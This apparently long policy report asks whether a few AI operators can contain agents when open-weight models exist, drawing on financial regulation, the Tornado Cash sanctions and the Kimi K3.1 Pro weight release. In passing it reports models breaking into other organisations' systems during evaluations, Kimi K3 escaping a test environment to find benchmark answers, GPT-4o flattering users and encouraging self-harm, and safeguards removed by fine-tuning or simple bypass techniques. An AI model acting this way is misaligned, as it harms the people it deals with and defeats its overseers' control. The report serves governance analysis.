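# Open-weight models and agent protocols: can a few operators contain AI agents?

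## What it means for a few operators to hold a boundary around AI agents

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It looks things up, writes and runs code, fills in forms, sends messages and in some cases buys and sells. As people and firms deploy more agents, the agents deal with one another as well as with humans. Some researchers expect these dealings to grow into markets of their own, which would move faster than anyone can follow and could be unstable.

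Under one proposal for protecting the ordinary economy, the few companies that supply the models and run the platforms would keep agents within set limits, roughly as licensed firms do at the edge of the financial system. Two developments put the proposal in doubt. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available for download. Shared protocols such as MCP (Model Context Protocol, for using outside tools and data) and A2A (Agent2Agent, for handing tasks to other agents) also let an agent running in one place act in many others.

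### The parts of an agent and the parties behind it

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model joined to a conventional program that keeps the model running and on task. This program is usually called a harness. It sends the model a text containing the goal, the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns only text, which names the next action. The harness carries out that action, such as making a payment or deleting a file, then adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop continues until the task is finished or someone interrupts it.

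Several parties may be involved in this loop. A developer trains the model and, if the model is closed, answers each call from its own servers or those of a chosen partner. A host owns the computers that run the harness. A platform packages the model and harness into a product that customers can set up. A payment firm moves the money when the agent spends it. The counterparty in any transaction is the shop, database, person or other agent that the agent deals with. An operator is whoever runs the model, the host or the platform and can therefore refuse, watch or stop the agent there. By this definition, a hobbyist with a downloaded model and a powerful computer is also an operator.

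Some companies control much more of an agent than others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found control split among model, harness, deployment and tools. OpenAI controls both the model and the harness of its ChatGPT Agent and can see the setting in which the agent works. HubSpot, a business software company, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers, who cannot inspect the models. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way those customers will use an agent. None of the companies has much control over what happens inside an external tool once an agent calls it.

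### The financial perimeter

British financial regulation has a precisely defined perimeter. HM Treasury (2026) defines it as the financial activities for which a firm needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Section 19 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, *The general prohibition*, bars everyone else from those activities unless they are exempt. A breach is a crime that carries a maximum penalty of two years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to the FCA's *PERG 8.23 Regulated activities*. According to the FCA's March 2026 perimeter report, the government and Parliament decide what falls inside the perimeter. They change it when a new product worries them. Buy-now-pay-later credit, for instance, was due to come under FCA regulation in July 2026.

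A licensed bank must establish who its customers are, watch their transactions and report suspicious ones. If it fails, the regulator can restrict its business or withdraw its licence. The perimeter therefore also affects people who hold no licence, such as fraudsters, because they usually need an account at a licensed firm. By supervising a limited number of firms, the state indirectly supervises a very large number of customers whom it could not realistically supervise one by one.

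### Sandbox economies and permeability

The closest equivalent for AI agents is the "sandbox economy" of Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind. It is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify such economies by origin and permeability. Someone may build one intentionally, for example as a safe place for experiments, or it may emerge as a by-product of many people adopting agents. Permeability is the extent to which events inside the economy can affect the world outside, and the reverse. An intentional, impermeable economy would be something like a sealed laboratory, while an emergent, fully permeable one is just agents taking part in the existing human economy. Tomašev and colleagues think the second will develop unless somebody intervenes.

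Their main reason for wanting insulation is speed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices collapsed, and the usual explanation is that automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could intervene. Agents that negotiate and trade at similar speeds could cause similar collapses in many more kinds of business, and in a permeable economy people would bear the losses. A boundary would contain those losses. Their proposed safeguards are a separate currency for agents, with supervised exchange into ordinary money, and automated overseers that can freeze a malfunctioning agent or quarantine a transaction before a human has looked at it.

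They do not want a complete seal, because a market that could affect nothing outside itself would be useless. But every channel through which the market acts on the world can also let harm out. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, calls this the leakage problem. It proposes replacing direct web access with vetted gateways and having a human approve outputs before they reach real systems. It concedes that the human check could fail if there is too much traffic to review or if a capable system manipulates its reviewers.

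The original account calls permeability the "critical and controllable design variable", but also says it is a collective property that no single actor controls. Both can be true if "controllable" means that enough actors together could set it, and the account does describe the task as a collective action problem. If one platform forbids its agents to trade with outsiders, its customers can move to a platform that allows it. The strict platform then loses business, and the economy as a whole stays about as permeable as before.

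The number of operators matters because three or four companies can plausibly reach an agreement, or a government can impose one on them, whereas millions of separate owners cannot coordinate in this way and would be very hard to police. Relying on a few operators in effect shrinks the collective action problem until it looks solvable. But the same authors also recommend open standards that would let agents from any provider find one another and do business, because they fear walled gardens. Their case is good on grounds of competition, though open standards also increase the number of parties that would have to cooperate to hold a boundary.

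### The case for relying on operators

Almost all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The exceptions are mostly from Chinese developers that have their own models. Twenty-three of the 30 agents are fully closed products, and the other seven have published harnesses. On these figures, three American companies could refuse service to most of the prominent agents in the world.

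The sample makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, though. The index includes only agents that are public products, work off the shelf without engineering skill, and have either a large following or a prominent developer. It would leave out agents that people build by connecting a downloaded model to a home-made harness, however many there were.

The developer of a closed model can also keep unusually good records. Every request arrives on machines that the developer or its partner runs, so the developer can log everything that goes into the model and everything that comes out. The developer can revoke access quickly, because each agent that depends on a cancelled account fails at its next call to the model. But revocation does not recall work that the agent has already handed to others, so Tomašev and colleagues want any stop mechanism to keep track of delegated tasks too.

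Practice looks less consistent than this. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that act autonomously have none, and some business platforms can only stop every agent at once. Twelve offer no usage monitoring or only tell users when they have hit a limit. These findings come from public documents and mostly concern controls offered to customers, so operators may well have better controls that they do not advertise.

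Any comparison should allow for the fact that operators contain closed models imperfectly too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that closed models in their own tests had got into other organisations' systems. The incidents also show that a complete log helps only if a person or program reads it in time. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It later found a fourth, from January, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which turned up no others as serious. Anthropic had the records, could search them on a very large scale and could stop the activity within a day, but for months it had not noticed the incidents.

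The larger difference from finance is that operators, for now, have few of a bank's legal obligations, though they have much of its capacity for control. A bank watches its customers because it would otherwise lose its licence. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the European Union's AI Act and the accompanying Code of Practice, finds that they place few specific requirements on model developers to oversee agents, and that the Code does not discuss emergency stops at the level of the model. The Act does require human oversight from companies that build systems on top of a model, but those companies will often lack the information about the model they need to do this well. In Britain, the FCA treats general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as outside its regulatory perimeter even when people consult them about money, although a model deployed specifically to give financial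 advice probably falls inside it.

### Four questions to ask of any agent

Whether a boundary holds depends on who can refuse to run the agent, who can see what it does, who can stop it, and who can refuse to deal with it. The first three concern where the agent runs, and the last concerns what it can reach. Either kind of control can exist entirely without the other, as two extreme arrangements show.

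| | Agent on a closed model, sold as a service | Agent on an open-weight model, on its owner's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse to run it? | The developer, the platform or the host | Only the owner |
| Who can see what it does? | The developer and platform see most of it; each counterparty sees its own dealings | The owner sees all of it; each counterparty sees its own dealings |
| Who can stop it? | The developer, the platform, the host or the user | Only the owner |
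| Who can refuse to deal with it? | Payment firms and counterparties | Payment firms and counterparties |

Many real cases fall in between. An owner who rents a server, for example, brings a host back into the first three rows. But the bottom row stays the same however the agent is hosted, and some writers would build the whole system of control there. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes placing the check at the point where an agent's action would have an irreversible effect. The agent may plan however it likes, but to complete the act it must present evidence attested by independent parties. Older institutions handle consequential acts in much the same way. A land registry requires the right signed documents before it transfers a house, but does not examine how the buyer reached the decision.

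Controlling what agents can reach also has weaknesses. It depends on many counterparties, most of whom would like the business, rather than on a few operators, except where the agent needs something that only a few firms supply, such as card payments. A counterparty also has to know that it is dealing with an agent, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied. Tomašev and colleagues raise the possibility of making it illegal to transact with unregistered agents. Counterparties would then have to refuse them, which would make the arrangement much more like the financial one.

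### When an owner gains by leaving

A boundary that operators hold binds only the owners who stay with those operators. A simple condition, offered purely as an illustration, describes when an owner would do better to go:

V > M + C + H

An owner has reason to move an agent outside the boundary when V > M + C + H. V is the value to the owner of whatever the boundary forbids. M is the loss from using a weaker model, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones. C is the value of the counterparties that will refuse to deal with the agent once it is outside, and H is the added cost of hosting it. Suppose the forbidden activity is worth $5,000 a month to the owner (all figures here are invented). If leaving costs $2,000 in poorer work, $1,500 in lost counterparties and $500 in hosting, the total is $4,000 and the owner leaves. If more counterparties refuse and C rises to $3,000, the total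 is $5,500 and the owner stays, even though operators have no more control than before over where the agent can run.

H may be negative if running an open model costs less than the fees for a closed one. V includes both forbidden profits and the gains from avoiding compliance. Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, which could put careful agents at a disadvantage against careless ones. The condition leaves out punishment. The financial perimeter adds the prospect of prison to the right-hand side, but an owner whom nobody can identify will discount that heavily.

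Economists know this problem from banking. *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (Goodhart, 2008) argued that effective regulation puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside it, so business moves outside. In this report's terms, a stricter boundary raises V. *Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) adds a second porous border, between states with different laws, which an agent's owner may be able to cross by renting a server abroad.

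The condition implies that, other things being equal, the owners with the highest V leave first, and these are the people who most want to do what the boundary exists to prevent. This seems more troubling for containment than the number of departures, because operators could keep nearly all agents inside and still lose the ones they most need to contain.

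## Tornado Cash: a financial perimeter faces software that nobody runs

Some financial services already run without a licensed firm, so finance and agent markets differ less than they first seem to. Tornado Cash, a program for hiding where cryptocurrency came from, is a well-documented case. In August 2022 the US Treasury barred Americans from dealing with it, although nobody, including its developers, could switch off its main parts. Economists have since measured the ban's effects, and courts have ruled on some of what it could lawfully cover.

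### How the mixer works

People use Tornado Cash mostly on Ethereum, a blockchain whose public ledger is maintained by thousands of computers. Anyone can read the sender, recipient and amount of every payment, so anyone who learns who owns an address can look up that person's other payments from it. A mixer such as Tornado Cash breaks this trail by pooling many people's money.

Each Tornado Cash pool takes deposits of one fixed size, such as 1 or 100 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency). *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes the steps. The user's software generates a random secret and computes from it a "commitment", a number that reveals nothing about the secret. In a 1 ETH pool, the user sends 1 ETH with the commitment, which the pool adds to its record of deposits. Later the user submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows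 that the user knows the secret behind some unspent commitment without revealing which one. The pool checks the proof and pays 1 ETH to a new address the user names. An observer can see the deposit and the withdrawal but cannot match them.

The privacy a pool provides depends on how many deposits it holds. If it holds N deposits, an observer with no other clues has a 1/N chance of tracing a withdrawal to the right one. A lone depositor therefore has no privacy, and each person who leaves slightly reduces the privacy of those who stay.

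The pools are smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that run when somebody sends them a transaction. The developers could at first alter them. Judge Don Willett recounts in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024) that they gave up that power in 2020 through a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty contracts permanently unchangeable. *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), reports that about 7,500 computers maintain Ethereum's ledger and that nobody can interfere with the pools without changing Ethereum itself.

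So the Treasury had no firm it could order to close them. It had sanctioned another mixer, Blender.io, three months earlier, but Blender.io was a business. The blockchain data company Bitquery points out that it had operators who could receive an order and turn off the service.

### From the sanctions to the verdict

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list on 8 August 2022. It said that criminals, notably North Korean hackers, had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. The listing covered the website and 37 smart contracts. In November, OFAC replaced it with a listing that named 53 Ethereum addresses. Six users sued, including a man who had donated to Ukraine through the mixer because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. A trial court sided with the Treasury in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit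 Court of Appeals reversed the ruling on 26 November 2024.

The appeal depended on the meaning of "property". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block property in which a foreign national has an interest. Willett, writing for three judges, held that property is something a person can own, and that ownership requires at least some control, including a right to keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the pools, so they don't meet that definition.

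The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services of any nature. But Willett wrote that a contract needs two parties, and a person who deposits money in a pool deals only with code. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with coins, but nobody can unplug the pools the way an owner can unplug a vending machine. Willett also rejected the argument that the pools are a service, because a service involves human effort and the pools are closer to a tool used to provide one.

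The ruling is a fairly narrow reading of one statute. The judges did not decide whether Tornado Cash could count as an entity open to sanctions. They noted that its developers could still disconnect any contract that remained changeable. They also acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving such technology beyond OFAC's reach, but left it to Congress to change the law.

OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, citing a review of "novel legal and policy issues", according to the law firm Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025). Government lawyers declared the case moot in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court, but the plaintiffs objected because they wanted a judgment. Although the Treasury gave up the listing, it conceded little about its powers. It had stressed that the appeal ruling covered only unchangeable contracts,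 according to *A whirlwind of change*, by the law firm Paul Hastings.

Prosecutors had meanwhile pursued the three founders. Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, and a court later convicted him of money laundering. An American indictment a year later charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. Storm's trial in New York ended on 6 August 2025, and Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted of conspiring* (2025) sets out the result:

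- On Count 1, conspiracy to commit money laundering, the jury could not agree.
- On Count 2, conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, it found Storm guilty. The maximum sentence is five years.
- On Count 3, conspiracy to violate the sanctions law, it could not agree.

The jury deadlocked on the two more serious charges, so the verdict did not settle them. Although nobody runs the mixer's pools, prosecutors persuaded the jury that the business built around them had an operator. Their case, as the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025) summarises it, was that the founders paid for infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million, and that Storm knew criminals were moving money through it.

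### How far use fell

Use of the mixer dropped at once. Brownworth and colleagues compared weekly averages on Ethereum before and after the announcement, using records from January 2020 to December 2023. Deposits fell from 1,184 a week to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of about 72%. Cristodaro and colleagues also studied BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, and found that activity on all three blockchains had shrunk by more than 90% within a month. The results probably differ mostly because Brownworth and colleagues averaged over years, while Cristodaro and colleagues measured the first weeks.

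Neither team had a similar, unsanctioned mixer for comparison. Cristodaro and colleagues also concede they cannot see where the missing users went, so some may have hidden their money by other means. Still, use fell sharply in the same week on three separate networks, and it is hard to think of a cause other than the sanctions.

The sanctions reduced use of Tornado Cash without changing the pools themselves. The main websites went offline, some exchanges blocked transfers involving the listed addresses, and major wallet programs disabled their links to the mixer or displayed warnings. Some of the companies that pass users' transactions to the network also refused to carry those involving the mixer. Anyone with enough technical skill could still use the pools directly, but most people rely on a website or a wallet. Cristodaro and colleagues suspect that shared wallet software partly explains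 why use fell almost as far on the two networks with weaker ties to American companies.

Studies disagree about whether the pools' holdings recovered after the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and that balances were still falling after March 2025. Brownworth and colleagues found that holdings recovered after an initial rush of withdrawals, and that all but the 100 ETH pool came to hold more on average than before the sanctions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Crypto privacy after sanctions* also reports persistent net inflows. These last two accounts seem right, because Cristodaro and colleagues' own totals of deposits and withdrawals imply that about 148,000 ETH remained in the Ethereum pools in June 2025. That is too much for a two-thirds fall from a little over 200,000 ETH followed by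 further decline.

The mixer thus had far fewer users, but they still had many deposits to hide among. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) counted 487 addresses that made deposits in the eight weeks after the announcement, of which only 75 had done so before. The other 412 may have belonged to new users, or to existing users who opened new addresses as a precaution.

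Cristodaro and colleagues saw no recovery after the delisting, but their data end three months later. Bitquery, which examined every Ethereum deposit from 2019 into 2026, finds that deposits have since passed their pre-sanction peak by 6.2%, with about a third fewer depositors. The pools now hold 273,304 ETH. Some demand for mixing has moved to a rival, Railgun, which screens deposits against lists of flagged addresses. Railgun handles 71% of mixer volume, according to NewsBTC's *Crypto mixing is back and criminals adapted faster than the rules did*.

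Criminals are still prominent users of Tornado Cash. On its busiest day of 2026, 23 July, it took in about $57 million. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026) attributes $44 million of that to one hacker, who deposited it in less than two hours. The sanctions had been lifted more than a year earlier, but they would not have stopped such a deposit. Willett noted that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

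### Why block builders could delay transactions but not exclude them

A transaction takes effect only when it enters a block, a batch of transactions that the network adds to its ledger every 12 seconds. Since September 2022, specialised firms called builders have assembled most blocks. Intermediaries called relays pass these blocks to a proposer, a participant picked at random by the network, who normally takes the one that pays the most. Brownworth and colleagues found that twelve builders produced about 79% of blocks, and operator-based containment relies on this kind of concentration.

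Many of these firms cooperated. Early on, relays that said they followed the sanctions list handled more than 80% of the blocks that came through this market, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023). All of them still let some listed transactions through, often on days when OFAC had just changed the list. Several large builders kept accepting Tornado Cash transactions until the trial court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. Builders responsible for 89% of blocks then stopped accepting them. After that, Titan Builder processed nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions handled by the twelve builders. It made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks between February and December 2023.

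One willing firm was enough to keep Tornado Cash transactions going through. If willing builders make a share s of all blocks, a transaction waits on average for 1/s blocks. With Titan alone, s is 0.106, so the wait is between nine and ten blocks, or just under two minutes. If s fell to 0.01, the wait would be twenty minutes, still short enough for a money launderer to tolerate. Blocking the transactions entirely would require s to be zero, but new builders can enter the market. Consistent with this, the study found only a small and statistically weak fall in the overall share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions after the ruling, but a much larger fall when it left out Titan and one other builder.

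Brownworth and colleagues think that the holdouts acted on principle, because blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions carried lower fees than other blocks. This is plausible but uncertain, since a block's average fee does not show what a builder gains by adding one more transaction. Their finding that cooperation weakened with distance from the user is better supported. Users reacted most strongly, builders reacted later and less completely, and proposers hardly changed their behaviour. The computers that maintain the ledger showed no sign of rejecting the blocks.

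After the delisting, *Why Ethereum Needs Fairness Mechanisms that Do Not Depend on Participants' Altruism* (2026) reported that state-driven exclusion had become too rare to measure. An Ethereum upgrade planned for the second half of 2026 would remove the need for relays but leave builders to decide what goes into a block, so a future sanction would probably fall on the same few firms.

### How a self-hosted agent differs

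An open-weight model is like the pools in that its published weights are complete and exist in many copies that the developer cannot recall. An agent running on those weights is more vulnerable, because it needs a particular computer and someone to pay for the power. Thousands of machines keep the pools available as a by-product of running Ethereum, and each user pays the fee for their own transaction. Stopping the pools would mean altering or halting a network that many other people use, whereas stopping an agent may only mean finding one machine and turning it off.

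The law can also reach a self-hosted agent more easily than it could reach the pools. The agent is much more like Willett's vending machine, since its owner can exclude other people from it and unplug it. If the authorities could find the owner, the reasoning that protected the pools would therefore give the owner little help.

But an agent is harder to refuse than a pool. A smart contract has a permanent public address, does the same thing every time and acts only when somebody triggers it, so a wallet company or builder could compare each transaction with OFAC's list. A self-hosted agent can open new accounts, switch to another model, try a different counterparty when one turns it away, and pass for a human customer, so a list of 53 addresses would soon be out of date.

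The large fall in Tornado Cash's use is also a poor guide to how similar pressure would affect self-hosted agents. A mixer provides less privacy as people leave, so each user who left for fear of the sanctions gave the others more reason to leave. An agent that writes phishing emails on its owner's computer works just as well after other owners stop using theirs. The exception is an agent that makes money by trading with other agents, because it would lose customers and suppliers as they withdrew.

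## Kimi K3.1 Pro and other open-weight releases: what a developer can no longer control

The developers of Tornado Cash gave up control of their pools in an elaborate ceremony, and an AI developer can do something similar by uploading a model's weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, at first only through its own apps and its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In its announcement, the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised to release the full weights by 4 November. It published them on 4 November on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

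For twelve days, Moonshot could refuse, watch or stop every agent that ran on the model. It can still do this for customers of its own service, but it has almost no such power over anyone who runs a downloaded copy, and it cannot get that power back.

### What happens to each control

Monitoring matters most, because a developer needs it to know when to use its other controls. A developer's logs cover only the requests that reach its own servers, and a copy on someone else's machine doesn't have to send anything back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers struggle even to learn how far an open-weight model has spread. After its models' break-ins, Anthropic could at least search its own transcripts. Nobody could do the same for every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because nobody holds all the transcripts.

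Developers of closed models also limit how many requests an account can make in a given time. In a fast-moving market of agents, a developer could slow thousands of them at once by lowering this rate limit. Someone running a downloaded model is limited only by hardware and running costs, which can be small. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models long hacking exercises that used up to 100 million tokens each (a token is a word or a fragment of one). At advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 on a closed Claude model, $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

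An account ban works on a closed model because people can use the model only through an account. If Moonshot bans someone from its API, they can still download the weights or get a copy from a friend.

Developers cannot make users of open-weight models adopt new safeguards. If a developer learns of a new way to misuse a closed model, it can update the safeguards for every user at once. With an open-weight model, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, and the people whose activities the update would block have the least reason to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Any changes Moonshot made in K3.1 Pro did not affect existing copies of K3.

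Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer fully withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. On 5 August 2025 the company released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. If evaluators had found the same faults in that model, OpenAI could have made it harder to find by removing its own copy from Hugging Face, but it could not have withdrawn the copies people already had. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month. Many of these are probably automated systems fetching the same files again, but a single surviving copy is enough to spread the model again.

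Many users are attracted to open-weight models because the developer no longer controls them. According to AISI, users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on it without worrying that a supplier will change or retire it. Safety researchers also need access to weights for some of their experiments.

### Safeguards inside the model

Some safeguards are separate programs that check each request and each answer. A developer can publish these filters alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them off. Other safeguards are part of the model itself, which the developer has trained to decline dangerous requests.

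Fine-tuning can remove those too. It trains a finished model further on a fairly small set of chosen examples, each of which adjusts the weights slightly to make the model behave more like the example. Developers use it to teach refusals, and businesses use it to adapt a model to tasks such as processing insurance claims. Anyone who has the weights can also use it to train the refusals away. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken them. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant training can only make removing them more laborious. Researchers have also stripped safeguards from closed models through the developers' own fine-tuning services, but in those cases the developer runs the training and can refuse to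 do it.

Many users of open models will not need to go that far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The study comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other open models. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop the model from helping to develop cyberattacks.

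A developer therefore has most influence before release, when it decides what the model learns. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for K3.1 Pro. According to Constantin, the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house hacking test, which uses real software flaws. A version trained on the removed material as well solved 90.5%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Removing the material thus reduced the improvement over K3 from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, or by about a sixth. That is a modest effect, and an owner with enough skill and computing power could try to reverse it by training the model on similar material.

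Casper and colleagues cite better results in biology, where filtering the training data substantially reduced what models knew about dangerous topics. They leave open whether filtering would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. They also recommend releasing models in stages, so that a developer can watch for unexpected uses while it still has control. Moonshot's API-only stage lasted only twelve days, whereas Anthropic took months to notice its models' break-ins even with complete logs.

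### How far open models trail

An owner who leaves a closed model for an open one usually gives up some quality, which is the term M in the condition for leaving (V > M + C + H). Researchers mostly express the gap as a length of time:

L = t − T

L is the lag, t is the date of measurement, and T is the first date on which a closed model matched the open model's current score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It had grown to 93 days by 3 December, although neither model had changed, because the lag grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon Ergo, the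 best American open-weight model on the index, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Raschka also gives lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026, so the lag has not declined steadily across these flagship releases.

Epoch AI, a research institute, found on its own index of general ability that the leading open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The lag was longer on its separate index of hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where closed models stood six to seven months earlier.

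In July 2026, AISI reported that open models lagged the best closed models on hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks that AISI built, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall for lack of either hacking skill or long-term planning. The longer lag may still be more relevant to agents, which must keep going over many steps.

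Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from task lengths collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted growth curves to these lengths for open and closed models and found a lag of about 4.4 months. With a doubling time of D months for closed models, a lag of L months means that closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

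r = 2^(L/D)

Mozilla's D is 5.5 months, so r is 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. This means the best closed models could do tasks about three-quarters longer than the best open ones could.

### Why the figures differ

These studies test different models on different dates, and some average over several models while others report only one. They also use different tests, which can change the ranking. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. If that index were used, the date T would be based on a different closed model.

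Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind on hacking than on everything else, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. It judged the model's overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025 and its hacking ability similar to that of one from February 2026. Timing may explain the difference. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has observed. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps, and GLM-5.3 came later, when the closed models had moved further ahead.

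None of these figures includes models that laboratories keep private, so open models are probably further behind the best closed models than the figures show.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much quality an owner gives up. Results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show how much this loss varies. AI SWE and Ultra Long Horizon are Amazon's own tests, and Amazon keeps AI SWE's tasks out of training data. The other tests are public.

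| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo | Best current closed model | Best previous-generation closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (agent work on a command line) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 65.2 | 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 70.2 | 9.0 |
| AI SWE (software tasks from Amazon's businesses) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 55.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (very long tasks) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 72.6 | 7.3 |

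Both open models score above the previous generation of closed models on every row, but their distance from the current generation varies widely. On DeepSWE an owner loses nothing by choosing Kimi, while on very long tasks the best closed model succeeds more than five times as often. Closed models went from 7.3 to 72.6 on those tasks in one generation, so a model slightly less than a generation behind has missed most of the improvement. M could be close to zero for an agent that fixes small bugs and very large for one that runs a project for days.

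### What it takes to run one

Having the right to download a model is of little use without a machine that can hold it. The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight to give bytes. Developers often train at 16 bits per parameter, but owners can compress the weights to 4 bits with some loss of quality. At 4 bits:

- a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 13.5 GB
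- Amazon Ergo, with 1.1 trillion, needs about 550 GB
- Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion, needs about 1,400 GB

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, which for an agent includes a growing record of its actions.

The smallest of these fits on one gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB and launched at $1,999 in January 2025. Ergo fits on a server with eight data-centre processors of 80 GB each, with 90 GB left for working memory. Such servers have typically sold for several hundred thousand dollars, so renting is more realistic for most people. At an assumed $3 an hour per processor, renting eight would cost about $17,000 a month. This would be H in the condition for leaving. Renting would also mean depending again on a hosting company, which could refuse the customer.

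Kimi K3.1 Pro needs more than one such server. Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* repeats Moonshot's recommendation of at least 64 processors for K3, which is about the same size, and advises against downloading the full model "as a workstation experiment". Eighteen 80 GB processors would be enough to hold the compressed weights, so the recommendation is presumably meant for owners who want to serve many users quickly. The processors need not be Nvidia's. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own systems.

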